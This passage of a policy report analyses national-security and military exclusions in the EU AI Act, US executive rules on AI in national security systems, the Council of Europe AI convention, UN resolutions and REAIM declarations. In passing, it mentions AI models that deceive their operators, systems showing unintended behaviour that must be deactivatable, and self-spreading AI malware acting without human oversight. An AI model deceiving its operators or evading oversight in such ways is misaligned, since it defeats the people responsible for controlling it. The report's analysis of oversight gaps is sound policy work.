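| Police force | Risk management, data quality, documentation, human oversight, accuracy and security, with an assessment before sale | Live identification in public only for listed purposes, such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack, with prior authorisation, an impact assessment and registration |
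| Shopping centre | The same as for the police | Follow the instructions, assign trained people to oversee it and keep its logs |
| Householder | The same wherever the product counts as high-risk | None, because the use is personal |

A company that sells AI to both civilian customers and intelligence services can make one version that complies with the Act and sell it to everybody. Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, argues in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) that such suppliers will in effect have to develop at least two versions, but Recital 24 does not require that. Vogiatzoglou is more persuasive in doubting that a separate version for intelligence services would often be worth the money. If so, many of these services will end up with software that meets the Act's standards anyway, though nobody will be checking how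 they use it.

A separate version does make sense when the civilian one would be illegal. The Act bans tools that build face databases by indiscriminately scraping photographs from the internet. The company could not sell such a tool to the police or the shopping centre, but the ban does not apply to one it supplies only to the intelligence service for national security.

A system's purpose can also change after it is sold. If the intelligence service uses its version to help the police with a murder inquiry, the Act covers that use, even if it is brief. Terrorism cases are harder to classify because terrorism is both a crime and the standard example of a threat to national security. Under the Commission's guidelines, the Act covers police work against threats to public security, so a search for the same suspect could fall inside or outside the Act depending on how the authorities describe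 their purpose.

### When civilians reuse a military system

Under Recital 24, anyone who uses a military AI system for civilian purposes must make sure it complies with the Act, unless it already does. The Commission's guidelines add that they must check this before using the system. A police force that took over an army's video-analysis system and repurposed it for a high-risk use could count as the system's provider, with all the duties of a manufacturer.

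It is unclear how the police would carry out those duties, which include documenting training data that may be classified and explaining design choices made by another organisation's engineers. *Europe's AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life* (Besliu, 2026) reports an argument from Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi that a check at this point comes too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how the developers collected the data or trained the model. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify replied that defence systems already have to meet procurement, certification and operational standards that are "de facto mandatory". Both could be right, because a system can be reliable enough for an army and still have been trained on data that no civilian authority could lawfully have used. If the army will not release the records, the police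 cannot lawfully reuse the system, but the Act depends on the police being willing to reach that conclusion.

### General-purpose models

The Act distinguishes an AI system, such as a chatbot or a face-recognition product, from the general-purpose model it is built on. Makers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy on copyright. The duties closest to a restraint commitment fall on makers of the most powerful models, who must also test for and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure their models against theft.

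The exclusion for military, defence and national security in Article 2(3) mentions only "AI systems", while the same article's exclusions for scientific research and for work before a product reaches the market name both "AI systems or AI models". Read literally, Article 2(3) therefore does not release anyone from the duties on models. The omission may be accidental, because the wording of the exclusion was largely settled before those duties existed. Slovenia's 2021 draft put no requirements on general-purpose AI, and the Council's 2022 text dealt with general-purpose "systems".

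The literal reading is almost certainly right for a company that sells one frontier model to both the public and a defence ministry. The model is on the market, and having a military customer doesn't remove the company's duties. The case would be harder for a company that sold a model only to armed forces. Its government would cite the opening paragraph of Article 2(3), which protects national powers over security "in any event", and would probably win.

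The Act's duties for frontier models begin when somebody places a model on the market, so a defence ministry that trained its own model and kept it in-house would not need the national-security exclusion in Article 2(3). Deleting the exclusion would therefore not bring a French or German military training run under those duties. Parliament and the Council would also have to change the condition that triggers them. China's 2023 rules on generative AI do not cover internal PLA models, in much the same way.

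### Dates and enforcement

The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025. The duties on general-purpose models also began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce those a year later. A year after the bans took effect, the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* noted that no authority had announced any action under them.

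Most of the duties in the face-recognition example come from the rules on high-risk systems, which were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as December 2027 for uses such as policing and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Governments and Parliament were due to negotiate the revision on 28 April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 define their ‘red lines’ for negotiations with European Parliament*. A delay would temporarily narrow the practical difference between the police and the intelligence service, although the ban on most live face recognition by police is already in force.

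### The challenge from the Court of Justice

Four years before the Act took effect, the EU's highest court rejected a similar claim about national security. France and Belgium required telephone and internet companies to keep records of everyone's communications, and campaigners, including the French group La Quadrature du Net, challenged the rules. Governments argued that the rules served national security, which Article 4(2) of the Treaty reserves to them. In *La Quadrature du Net* (October 2020), the Court of Justice held that a national-security purpose alone "cannot render EU law inapplicable". EU law did not cover what state agencies did entirely by themselves, but it applied once a state placed obligations on private companies in a field that EU law regulates.

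The judgment also defined national security as a state's overriding interest in keeping its vital functions and its society safe. This includes preventing and punishing activities, such as terrorism, that could seriously destabilise the country's basic structures. The Court distinguished such threats from ordinary crime and from the general risk of disorder. In a later case, *SpaceNet*, the Court required a threat that is "genuine and present or foreseeable" before a state could order the indiscriminate retention of data (Prabu and Wisniak, 2026, *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*).

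Vogiatzoglou argues that Article 2(3) contradicts this case law. The Court had separated purely governmental activity from activity that involves private firms, and the Act exempts both. In the Verfassungsblog article, Vogiatzoglou treats the Court's rulings as part of the EU's primary law, which overrides ordinary legislation, so the Court could narrow the exclusion. Vogiatzoglou also shows that the wording was deliberate, since governments had put nearly the same clause into a draft privacy regulation in 2021, soon after they lost in court. That regulation never became law.

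The claim of a contradiction probably goes too far. In 2020 the Court was interpreting a directive that already regulated telephone companies, and it refused to let governments remove those companies from the directive's scope. Article 2(3) sets the scope of a new law, and legislators are normally free to leave things out of a law they are writing. Constantino and van der Linden's narrower conclusion, that the Treaty did not require the AI Act to exempt national security, is easier to defend. If they are right, the exemption was largely a political choice, although Recital 24 presents it as a consequence of the Treaty.

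Governments have two replies, and the one France has pressed hard concerns the EU's legal authority. After the Court of Justice's 2020 judgment, the French government asked the country's highest administrative court to disregard it, arguing that the Court of Justice had exceeded its powers. In April 2021 the French court declined to do so, but it allowed most of the data retention to continue because of the terrorist threat. France's objection is to EU control, so it would not stop France from accepting limits in a treaty it had signed.

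The other argument for the exclusion is secrecy. The Act lets civilian regulators demand documents and has suppliers and public bodies register high-risk systems in a database. An intelligence service that complied would reveal to outsiders which tools it uses and perhaps what those tools cannot detect. This concern is legitimate, but it does not justify exempting intelligence services from every rule. The Act already lets police and border agencies register their systems in a part of the database that the public can't see. A similar arrangement for intelligence services, with inspectors who hold security clearances, would have protected most of the same secrets, much as managed access does for chemical plants. During the drafting, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law also argued that the Act mostly requires systems to be accurate, robust and secure, which an intelligence service ought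 to want.

Article 2(3) excludes national security from the AI Act's scope, but EU and national courts can review a government's claim that something concerns national security. The Court of Justice has already held that road safety and the organisation of the courts do not count as national security. Spain's government refused to release the source code of BOSCO, a program that decides who gets help with electricity bills, partly on national security grounds. The Spanish Supreme Court ordered the release in 2025. BOSCO predates the AI Act, so the ruling does not interpret Article 2(3), but it shows how a court might treat a far-fetched claim.

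The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the exclusion authoritatively. Somebody has to bring a case first, and people rarely know that a secret system has been used on them. In February 2026 Prabu and Wisniak were still urging campaigners to litigate over the exclusion. They discuss a possible case over Hungary, which outlawed Pride events in 2025 and allowed face recognition to be used on participants. But Hungary had not invoked national security, so the case would test the Act's bans and might never reach the exclusion in Article 2(3).

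### What still applies

A system outside the AI Act is still subject to other law. Article 2(7) leaves EU data protection law untouched. That law has its own exclusion for national security, but the 2020 judgment limits it to purely governmental activity, so an intelligence contractor that processes Europeans' personal data may still have to comply. The European Convention on Human Rights has no national-security exclusion at all, and in May 2021 its court ruled that Britain's mass interception of communications had violated the right to privacy. (The Council of Europe's newer convention on AI does let states leave national security out.)

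National laws vary widely. The Dutch intelligence services statute requires attention to the accuracy and completeness of data and the quality of algorithms, which Constantino and van der Linden suggest may come close to what the AI Act would have required. French law has done more to expand the services' powers. A 2015 act allowed them to run algorithms over large sets of communications metadata to search for terrorists, and a 2024 law extended the method to foreign interference.

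Experts disagree about how much these other laws protect people. Anton Ekker, a Dutch digital-rights lawyer, told Maggiore and colleagues that an exception in the Act does not make a practice legal, because constitutions still protect fundamental rights. Rosamunde van Brakel, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, answered that oversight under these laws mostly begins after the harm, and that the people affected are often in no position to complain. Ekker is right that many legal limits on surveillance still apply despite the exclusion. Very few apply to the development of dangerous models, because privacy and human-rights law limits what a state does to people, not what it builds.

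The EU restricts one kind of military AI through its budget. The 2021 regulation that set up the European Defence Fund bars grants for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control over decisions to select and strike people. It allows work on early warning and on defences against such weapons. The EU can therefore set conditions on military AI that it funds, even though Article 4(2) reserves national security to the member states. But the condition does not affect weapons that governments develop with their own money. Besliu describes two EU-funded projects, an €18 million one on AI for military settings where data are scarce and a €13.5 million one on defending military networks. No EU institution has the authority to track such systems after the projects end.

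## 2019 to January 2025: separate American rules for national security systems

The United States has no law like the EU's AI Act. Until January 2025, most federal AI rules covered the government's own use of AI, and presidents issued them by executive order or memorandum. These general rules left out the military and the intelligence agencies, much as the EU's Act does. But the White House expected those agencies to follow separate rules, and it issued a detailed set in October 2024.

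### What counts as a national security system

A definition that Congress wrote for computer security separates the two sets of rules. It appears in *Public Printing and Documents*, the title of the U.S. Code that covers federal information policy. A national security system is an information system that an agency or its contractor uses or operates and that meets any of six tests. A system qualifies if it involves intelligence activities, code-making and code-breaking for national security, command of military forces, or equipment that is an integral part of a weapon. It also qualifies if it is critical to directly fulfilling a military or intelligence mission, or if the government protects it at all times as classified.

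Congress exempted routine business systems such as payroll and logistics, but only from the test about critical missions. The Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the government's classification system, concluded that routine applications still count as national security systems if they pertain to intelligence, codes or weapons. An AI tool that sorts job applicants would therefore probably be a national security system at the CIA, but probably not at an army recruiting office.

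Each agency decides which of its own systems qualify. *Guideline for Identifying an Information System as a National Security System* (Barker, 2003), a manual from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, provides a checklist with one question for each test, and a single yes qualifies the system. The manager of a military or intelligence mission can also designate a system that another agency owns. If the owner disagrees, it can take the dispute to the Office of Management and Budget, the White House budget office. That check works only when two agencies disagree, and nobody else in government has much reason to object when an agency wants its own system in the category. The people whose data the system processes have no part in the procedure.

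The category of national security systems descends from the Warner Amendment of 1981, which let the Pentagon buy computers for these purposes outside the ordinary federal procurement rules. Today such systems are exempt from most of the budget office's authority over information security, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) acts as their National Manager. Separate rules are not always weaker, since the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) sets cybersecurity requirements for these systems that "are equivalent to or exceed" those for other federal systems.

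### Two executive orders and the budget office

The United States began separating national security from the rest of its AI policy in February 2019, when President Donald Trump signed an executive order to promote American AI and a separate national security memorandum on protecting the country's lead in AI. In December 2020 Trump signed Executive Order 13960, *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*. It set nine principles for AI in government and required agencies to publish inventories of their unclassified uses. The order excluded the Department of Defense and every agency wholly within the intelligence community. At other agencies, it excluded AI in defence or national security systems, as defined by statute "or as determined by the agency".

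Those last words made the exemption self-judging, at least on paper, because an agency could keep an AI tool out of the public inventory by determining that it belonged to a national security system, even if the tool met none of the six statutory tests. Under the order, the excluded bodies were expected to follow other guidelines, such as the ethical principles that the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence had adopted earlier in 2020. The Pentagon's principles are sensible but general. One is that it should be possible to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. The order did not assign anyone outside the department to check that it followed the principles.

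Section 4.8 of President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, gave White House officials 270 days to draft a memorandum on AI in national security systems and on other military and intelligence uses. The memorandum had to require specific risk-management practices wherever such AI might affect the rights or safety of Americans and, "in appropriate contexts", of foreigners. It also had to address hostile uses of AI by other countries.

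The order's best-known provision required companies to report their largest training runs and the results of safety tests, but an intelligence agency that trained an equally large model itself would not have had to file such a report. The EU's duties on frontier models leave a similar gap for models that stay in-house.

For the rest of the government, the budget office issued Memorandum M-24-10 in March 2024. Agencies had to test AI that could affect people's rights or safety, and stop using it after 1 December 2024 if it did not meet minimum standards. Where practicable, they also had to tell people when AI had influenced a decision against them. The memorandum did not cover AI used as a component of a national security system.

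### The 2024 framework and its prohibited uses

Biden signed National Security Memorandum 25 on 24 October 2024, about three months after the draft was due. The public text, which AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024) reproduces, covers subjects including visas for engineers and chip supply. Section 4.2 called for a companion document to serve as a "counterpart" to M-24-10. The White House published that document the same day as the *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). Every federal agency's use of AI was to fall under either M-24-10 or the framework. But the memorandum's definition of a covered agency excluded the Executive Office of the President.

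The framework prohibited nine uses of AI, including tracking people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, unlawfully suppressing free speech or access to a lawyer, and unlawfully disadvantaging anyone because of race, sex, religion or similar characteristics. Agencies also could not use AI to infer a person's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone, or to detect emotions without a lawful and justified reason. AI could not make the final decision on anyone's immigration classification. An intelligence report based solely on AI had to carry a warning. Agencies could use AI to estimate how many civilians a strike might kill only if the software was rigorously tested and trained people oversaw the estimate.

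Several of these prohibitions added little because they covered only conduct that was already unlawful. Others only set conditions. An agency could meet the one on casualty estimates, for example, by testing its software and training its staff.

The ninth prohibition barred agencies from removing a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extended the rule to the warnings and analysis that a president would see before deciding. The rule allowed AI in early-warning systems as long as a person stayed in the loop, but the framework did not define what that person had to do. An officer with two minutes to confirm a machine's warning would arguably meet the requirement. The prohibition was still the framework's clearest limit on a military use of AI, and the framework gave no official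 the power to waive it.

### High-impact uses and minimum practices

The White House framework prohibited some uses of AI and classed others as high-impact. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could create significant risks to security, rights or safety. The framework presumed that certain activities were high-impact, including tracking people in real time by biometrics alone for military or police action, classifying someone as a suspected terrorist, and using AI alone to produce finished intelligence analysis.

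Two items on that list resemble uses that a restraint commitment might try to limit. One was AI for designing or handling sensitive chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials that might unintentionally become weapons. The other was malicious software that would let AI rewrite code in risky ways without human oversight, spread by itself or damage critical infrastructure. The framework allowed both uses with safeguards, so an agency could deploy a self-spreading AI cyberweapon as long as it followed the minimum practices and other applicable law.

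Before a high-impact use, an agency had to assess the system's purpose, expected benefits, possible failures and data in writing. It was not supposed to use the system if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. It had to test the system in a realistic setting and, "to the extent practicable", have someone outside the development team evaluate it. Operators needed training, including on the danger of trusting the system too readily, and a human had to be accountable for decisions based on it. After deployment, the agency had to keep monitoring the system and have people review it periodically. Each year, it had to send an inventory of its high-impact uses to the president's national security adviser.

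These duties resemble what the EU requires for high-risk systems. The weakness was that the evaluator from outside the development team could be the agency's own chief AI officer. That officer was also supposed to promote AI inside the agency, remove barriers to its use and decide whether to waive the safeguards.

Under the memorandum, the AI Safety Institute, a civilian body in the Commerce Department, was also to test at least two frontier models from willing companies before release. But its responsibilities "do not extend to" evaluating AI for the government's national security uses, according to the text in AGORA. The agencies that wanted to use a system would evaluate it themselves. The NSA and the Energy Department were to build classified tests of how AI models could be misused to create cyber and nuclear dangers.

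The framework gave federal employees, soldiers and people with job offers some procedural rights, including notice when AI informed an adverse employment decision and a way to appeal to a human. It gave no similar rights to travellers whom an algorithm had helped label as terrorist suspects. Security is an obvious reason not to notify suspects, but it does not explain why the framework offered them no appeal to someone with a security clearance.

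### Autonomy in weapons

Under the framework, weapons remained subject to Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a version from 2012. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further intervention by an operator. Michael Horowitz, the official whose office oversaw the update, told reporters that it was "not a major policy change" and "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense.

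The directive's central standard is that weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. The directive does not define "appropriate". American diplomats had explained in 2018 that the word was deliberately flexible, because the right amount of judgment depends on the weapon and the circumstances. The standard does not require a person to approve each target. A commander who decides where and when to release an autonomous weapon, understanding how it will behave there, may have exercised enough judgment.

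An autonomous weapon normally needs two senior approvals, one before formal development and another before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. In the first review they verify, among other things, that the weapon is designed to attack only within the time and area the commander intended, and to stop or request more input if it can't. They also verify that the military has planned realistic tests and done a preliminary legal review. Before fielding, they look for evidence that the tests have taken place under conditions in which an enemy might try to interfere. Later software changes need further testing.

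Weapons are exempt from the senior review if an operator selects the targets, or if they are supervised systems that defend a base, ship or drone by shooting at incoming equipment such as missiles. Systems that attack equipment by non-lethal, non-kinetic means, such as jamming, are also exempt. All of these must still go through ordinary procurement and legal checks. The Pentagon's directive does not cover autonomous cyber capabilities, but the 2024 framework covered part of that gap with its entry on malicious software.

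### Waivers and secrecy

Officials could waive some requirements under both documents, but the conditions were very different.

| | 2024 framework | 2023 weapons directive |
|---|---|---|
| What an official could waive | One or more minimum practices for a particular AI application | The senior reviews |
| Who decided | The agency's chief AI officer, after consulting civil liberties or other officials | The deputy secretary of defense, at the request of one of the senior reviewers |
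| Grounds | A written finding that the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security | "Urgent military need", which the directive does not define |
| Time limit | One year, renewable | None stated |
| Whom the official had to tell | Agency leaders immediately; the department head and the national security adviser within three days | Nobody specified |

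The directive's waiver is looser, but it would only let a program go ahead without senior officials verifying that the weapon had been tested, reviewed for legality and designed for human judgment. Those duties are in other parts of the directive, so they would still apply.

Congress has since added some outside scrutiny through two defence laws, which still let the Pentagon change the directive. The first, in December 2023, required the Pentagon to tell the defence committees when it made a change. The second, a year later, required annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, including any waivers.

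The memorandum, the framework and the directive were all public, but the memorandum had a classified annex on sensitive matters, including how to counter hostile uses of AI. Departments had to publish any categories they added to the lists of prohibited and high-impact uses, though they could put some in classified annexes. The framework did not require anyone to publish the inventories. Each department would publish a yearly total of its waivers and the number still active. An outsider might learn, for example, that the intelligence agencies had fourteen active waivers, but not whether they had skipped bias testing for a translation tool or operator training for a targeting system. Civil liberties officers had to describe every waiver in their existing annual reports, which by statute go to Congress, partly in classified form.

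### The argument over speed and self-policing

The administration's main argument was competition. The memorandum warned that the United States "risks losing ground to strategic competitors" if it did not adopt AI with "responsible speed". Axios' *White House lays out AI national security guidance* (2024) reported that the memorandum directed agencies to buy the most powerful systems available. The memorandum also directed agencies to approve them faster for use in national security systems. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, argued in a speech the day the memorandum was released that safeguards would speed up adoption, because officials hesitate to use tools they do not trust.

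Sullivan was probably right about ordinary uses. An analyst who wants to summarise documents with a chatbot benefits from a clear list of what is forbidden. For high-impact uses, the assessments and tests take time, which is probably why the framework allowed a waiver where a safeguard would unacceptably impede critical operations.

The case for secrecy is strongest for the inventories, because a list of what each agency uses AI to find would help a foreign intelligence service avoid detection. The case is weaker for waivers, since a department could usually name the safeguard it had skipped and give a general reason without revealing the operation.

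*White House Publishes Memorandum and Framework for Governing the Use of AI*, by the privacy organisation EPIC, noted that both documents state the need to protect human rights, civil liberties and privacy. Patrick Toomey, a lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), said that the policy did not go nearly far enough and that national security agencies should not be left to police themselves. Earlier in 2024, Toomey and Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice had proposed that the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, oversee them.

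The ACLU's criticism was fair. The chief AI officers, the department heads and the national security adviser all served the president, and the framework states that it creates no right that anyone can enforce in court. Someone harmed by an AI system could still sue under the Constitution or a statute, but not over an agency's failure to follow the framework. Congress could ask questions and withhold money, but only if it knew enough about what agencies were doing.

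Even so, the separate track required more than a scope exclusion does. If an intelligence service wanted to identify people in the street by live face recognition so that police could arrest them, the EU's AI Act would require nothing of it as long as it acted purely for national security. The American framework would have presumed the use to be high-impact and required an assessment, a realistic test, trained operators and an entry in the inventory. Officials would have had instructions to follow, and anyone evading them would have had to falsify or omit records, which an inspector general might later have discovered.

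It is unknown how well these rules would have worked. Agencies had 180 days, until 22 April 2025, to begin following the minimum practices, but Biden left office on 20 January. The prohibitions applied without that delay, but three months is too short to judge them, especially from outside the government. The new administration later repealed the memorandum and ordered a rewrite of the weapons directive.

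For an agreement with China, the more important gap is that neither document limited how capable a model an agency could train. The framework's safeguards applied before an agency used a high-impact system, and it exempted most basic and applied research. The Deputies Committee of the National Security Council, a group of officials just below cabinet rank, could have amended the framework to add such a limit. If Biden had promised Beijing a cap on some military or intelligence use of AI, the committee could have added that too, without a vote in Congress. A later president could have removed it just as easily, so Beijing would have had good reason to ask for something more durable.

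## 2023 to early 2026: international texts that separate civilian from military AI

The first binding international treaty on AI opened for signature on 5 September 2024, seven weeks before the White House published its framework, and the United States signed it that day. A treaty would be harder to cancel than a presidential memorandum, but this one excludes national defence and lets each government exclude national security. The UN General Assembly's main texts on AI from the same period cover only civilian uses. Governments mostly discussed military AI at separate summits, whose declarations are not binding.

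### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law requires governments to respect all three in their own use of AI. They must also address the risks from companies' AI, though each government can choose how. Eleven non-member states, including the United States, Japan and Israel, joined the negotiations, but China did not.

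Article 3 of the convention (Council of Europe, 2024) treats national security and national defence differently. Under paragraph 2, a government "shall not be required to apply this Convention" to AI activities related to protecting its national security interests, with the "understanding" that these activities comply with international law, including human-rights law, and respect the country's democratic institutions. Paragraph 4 has no such qualification: "Matters relating to national defence do not fall within the scope of this Convention."

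Paragraph 2 therefore lets a government choose whether to apply the Convention to its intelligence services, while paragraph 4 excludes its army whatever the government chooses. The Convention does not say who decides whether an activity really relates to national security.

The Council of Europe's explanatory report (2024) interprets paragraph 2 fairly narrowly. If a government uses one AI system for both national security and something else, the Convention still covers the other use. It also covers ordinary police work unless national security interests are at stake. Contractors get the same exemption as the agencies they work for, as they do under the EU's AI Act. The report may help in understanding the Convention, but is not an authoritative interpretation of it.

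The AI treaty's defence exclusion borrows a sentence from the Council of Europe's 1949 Statute, which puts national defence outside the organisation's scope. Yet the Council's best-known treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, does apply to armies. In 2011 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Britain had failed to investigate properly the deaths of civilians at the hands of its soldiers in Iraq. The Statute made it easy to exclude defence from the AI treaty, but probably did not require it.

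### How the national-security clause changed

A draft that the Council of Europe (2023) published in December 2023 lists the options negotiators were considering. The narrowest would have let a government restrict particular provisions when necessary to protect "essential national security interests". The loosest would have been a self-judging exception, protecting any measures that a government "determines are necessary". Two intermediate versions would have exempted AI activities that protected essential security interests, but only if those activities complied with international law.

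The final clause resembles the intermediate versions but is weaker in two ways. It drops the word "essential", so any national security interest qualifies, and it replaces "if" with "with the understanding that". Under the draft wording, an intelligence service that used AI to violate human rights would arguably have lost its exemption from the Convention for that activity. The final wording leaves this unclear. The European Commission (2025), in a proposal to the EU's governments, read the phrase as a requirement that national security activities "must be, in any case," consistent with human-rights law. Even on that reading the clause adds little, because these governments already had human-rights obligations. The negotiators did, however, reject the openly self-judging version.

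Campaigners had asked for something closer to the narrowest option. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2023), which had also opposed the EU's exclusion, pointed out that human-rights treaties already let governments restrict rights for national security, but only through clear laws and only where necessary and proportionate. In September 2023, civil society groups urged negotiators to treat national security that way or not mention it at all, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), from the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP). The Council's Parliamentary Assembly later proposed limits on the exemption too, according to CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty*.

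*Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI*, a 2024 article on the international law blog Opinio Juris, calls the security clause in paragraph 2 a "blanket exemption". That description fits the defence clause better. The security clause leaves room to argue about which uses of a system it covers, but the Convention has no court of its own to settle this.

### Who wanted the exemption

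It is hard to tell which governments pressed for the national-security exemption, because they negotiated the difficult parts in confidence. The legal scholar Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reviewed the available drafts and asked the secretariat for more, but it replied that the preparatory documents, including the positions of different states, were not open to the public. Statewatch's *Council of Europe Convention on Artificial Intelligence* cites a report by the news site Euractiv that negotiators excluded civil society from the drafting group at the request of the United States, so that countries' positions would not become public.

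The best-documented American demand was that the Council of Europe's AI treaty cover only public bodies, leaving out private companies. The Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty* (2024) lists the United States, Canada, Israel, Japan and the United Kingdom as the countries that wanted this. The dispute is separate from the one over national security, though people sometimes confuse them, because a government could want the treaty to exclude companies but still cover intelligence agencies.

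European governments wanted an exemption without American persuasion. The EU's member states had unanimously approved a very similar exclusion for the AI Act in November 2022, while the Convention was still at an early stage. Vogiatzoglou's Verfassungsblog article attributes both exemptions to the same national political will, which is probably right. Most likely, nearly all the negotiators wanted some exemption and argued mainly about its wording.

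### What the Convention would change

Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, noted that the Convention would not affect Israel's use of AI to select and attack targets in Gaza, according to Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights*. Israel signed the Convention on the first day without giving up any military use of AI.

Removing both clauses would not make the Convention a commitment to restraint. Paragraph 3 of the same article exempts research and development on systems not yet made available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. As with the AI Act, a defence ministry that kept its model in-house would not need the other exclusions. The Convention's duties also do not limit what a model can do.

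The Convention has not entered into force, so it does not yet bind anyone. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists 21 signatories, counting the EU as one. Only the EU has ratified, on 15 May 2026. The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three from members of the Council of Europe, and the EU is not a member. The Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) showed no further progress by late November. The Global Governance Institute doubted in 2024 that the US Senate would approve any major new human-rights treaty, and there is little reason to be more hopeful now.

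The EU's ratification also brings in the AI Act's own exclusion, because the EU committed in an attached declaration to apply the Convention's principles to private actors through that Act.

### The UN texts

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on AI. The United States proposed it, and China and 122 other countries co-sponsored it, according to DW's *UN General Assembly adopts first AI resolution* (2024). The official record, the General Assembly's *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024), shows that it passed without a vote. The resolution encourages countries to make AI safe and use it for development. Its preamble, which the Emerging Technology Observatory reproduces, defines the systems it covers as "artificial intelligence systems in the non-military domain".

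China proposed the next resolution, on helping poorer countries build their AI capacity. The Assembly adopted it by consensus in July 2024 with American support, and it too covers only non-military AI. In September the Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, whose opening paragraphs limit its goals to "the non-military domain". In the Compact, member states promised to create an international scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on how to govern it. The Assembly set up both in August 2025, again without a vote, and limited them to non-military matters.

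The United States and China each included the military exemption in their own UN resolution and supported the other's, so neither government can fairly describe it as the other side's evasion.

This separation is partly explained by how the UN divides its work, because it usually handles weapons in a separate committee on disarmament, and a resolution about development is an unusual place to regulate armies. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a separate resolution on military AI, which affirmed that international law applies to it and asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. That is a much smaller task than the scientific panel's, which is to publish regular assessments of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts.

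The limit matters most for that panel. Armies can still learn from its work on civilian models, since a model that deceives its operators is as much a problem for an army as for a bank. But the panel has no mandate to examine whether AI makes nuclear crises more dangerous, or how far military programs have fallen behind civilian ones on safety. American and Chinese officials could use a shared source of facts on both questions.

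American support for the UN's work on AI did not last. In February 2026 the General Assembly approved the panel's forty members by 117 votes to two, with the United States and Paraguay against. The United States objected that the UN should not govern AI. Nobody appears to have objected that the panel should cover military AI.

### Declarations about military AI

The main American text on military AI is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The State Department presented it in February 2023 and issued a revised version that November. Governments that endorse it agree to review the legality of weapons, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, train their personnel and test systems throughout their life cycles. Many of the commitments, including one to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways, come from existing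 Pentagon policy. The Declaration is not legally binding and provides for no inspections.

The February version also called for human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the November version left that out. Biden's framework for American agencies and the document from a summit in Seoul used nearly the same words a year later.

That summit was one of three in the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) series, which the Netherlands and South Korea started. Each summit produced a non-binding document.

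| Document | Endorsing states | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | More than 50 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 version | More than 50 | Yes, as its author | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | More than 60 | Yes | No |
| Pathways to Action, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 at the summit, 45 on a later list | No | No |

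China refused to sign the document in Seoul, but some of its resistance was evidently to the forum rather than the substance. Two months later, Xi Jinping agreed with Biden that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

### A Coruña

The third summit met in A Coruña, Spain, on 4 and 5 February 2026. Of the 85 countries attending, 35 signed a commitment to 20 principles, according to *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026), a Reuters report in the Pakistani newspaper Dawn. The principles affirm human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encourage clear chains of command, risk assessments and robust testing. They also encourage governments to share information about how they oversee military AI, "where consistent with national security". Even this voluntary military document therefore contains a national-security exemption, and each government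 would presumably decide when to use it.

More governments signed afterwards. RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, counted 40 by 26 February, and the *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) from Spain's Foreign Ministry lists 45. The 45 include Britain, France and Pakistan, but none of the other six nuclear-armed states. RSIS noted that this was the first summit document that neither the United States nor China had endorsed, and was unsure whether there would be a fourth summit.

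Most of the published reasons for the refusals come from others rather than from the countries that refused. Several delegates told Reuters that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UN disarmament researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies, even non-binding ones. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described a "prisoner's dilemma" in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves more than their adversaries do.

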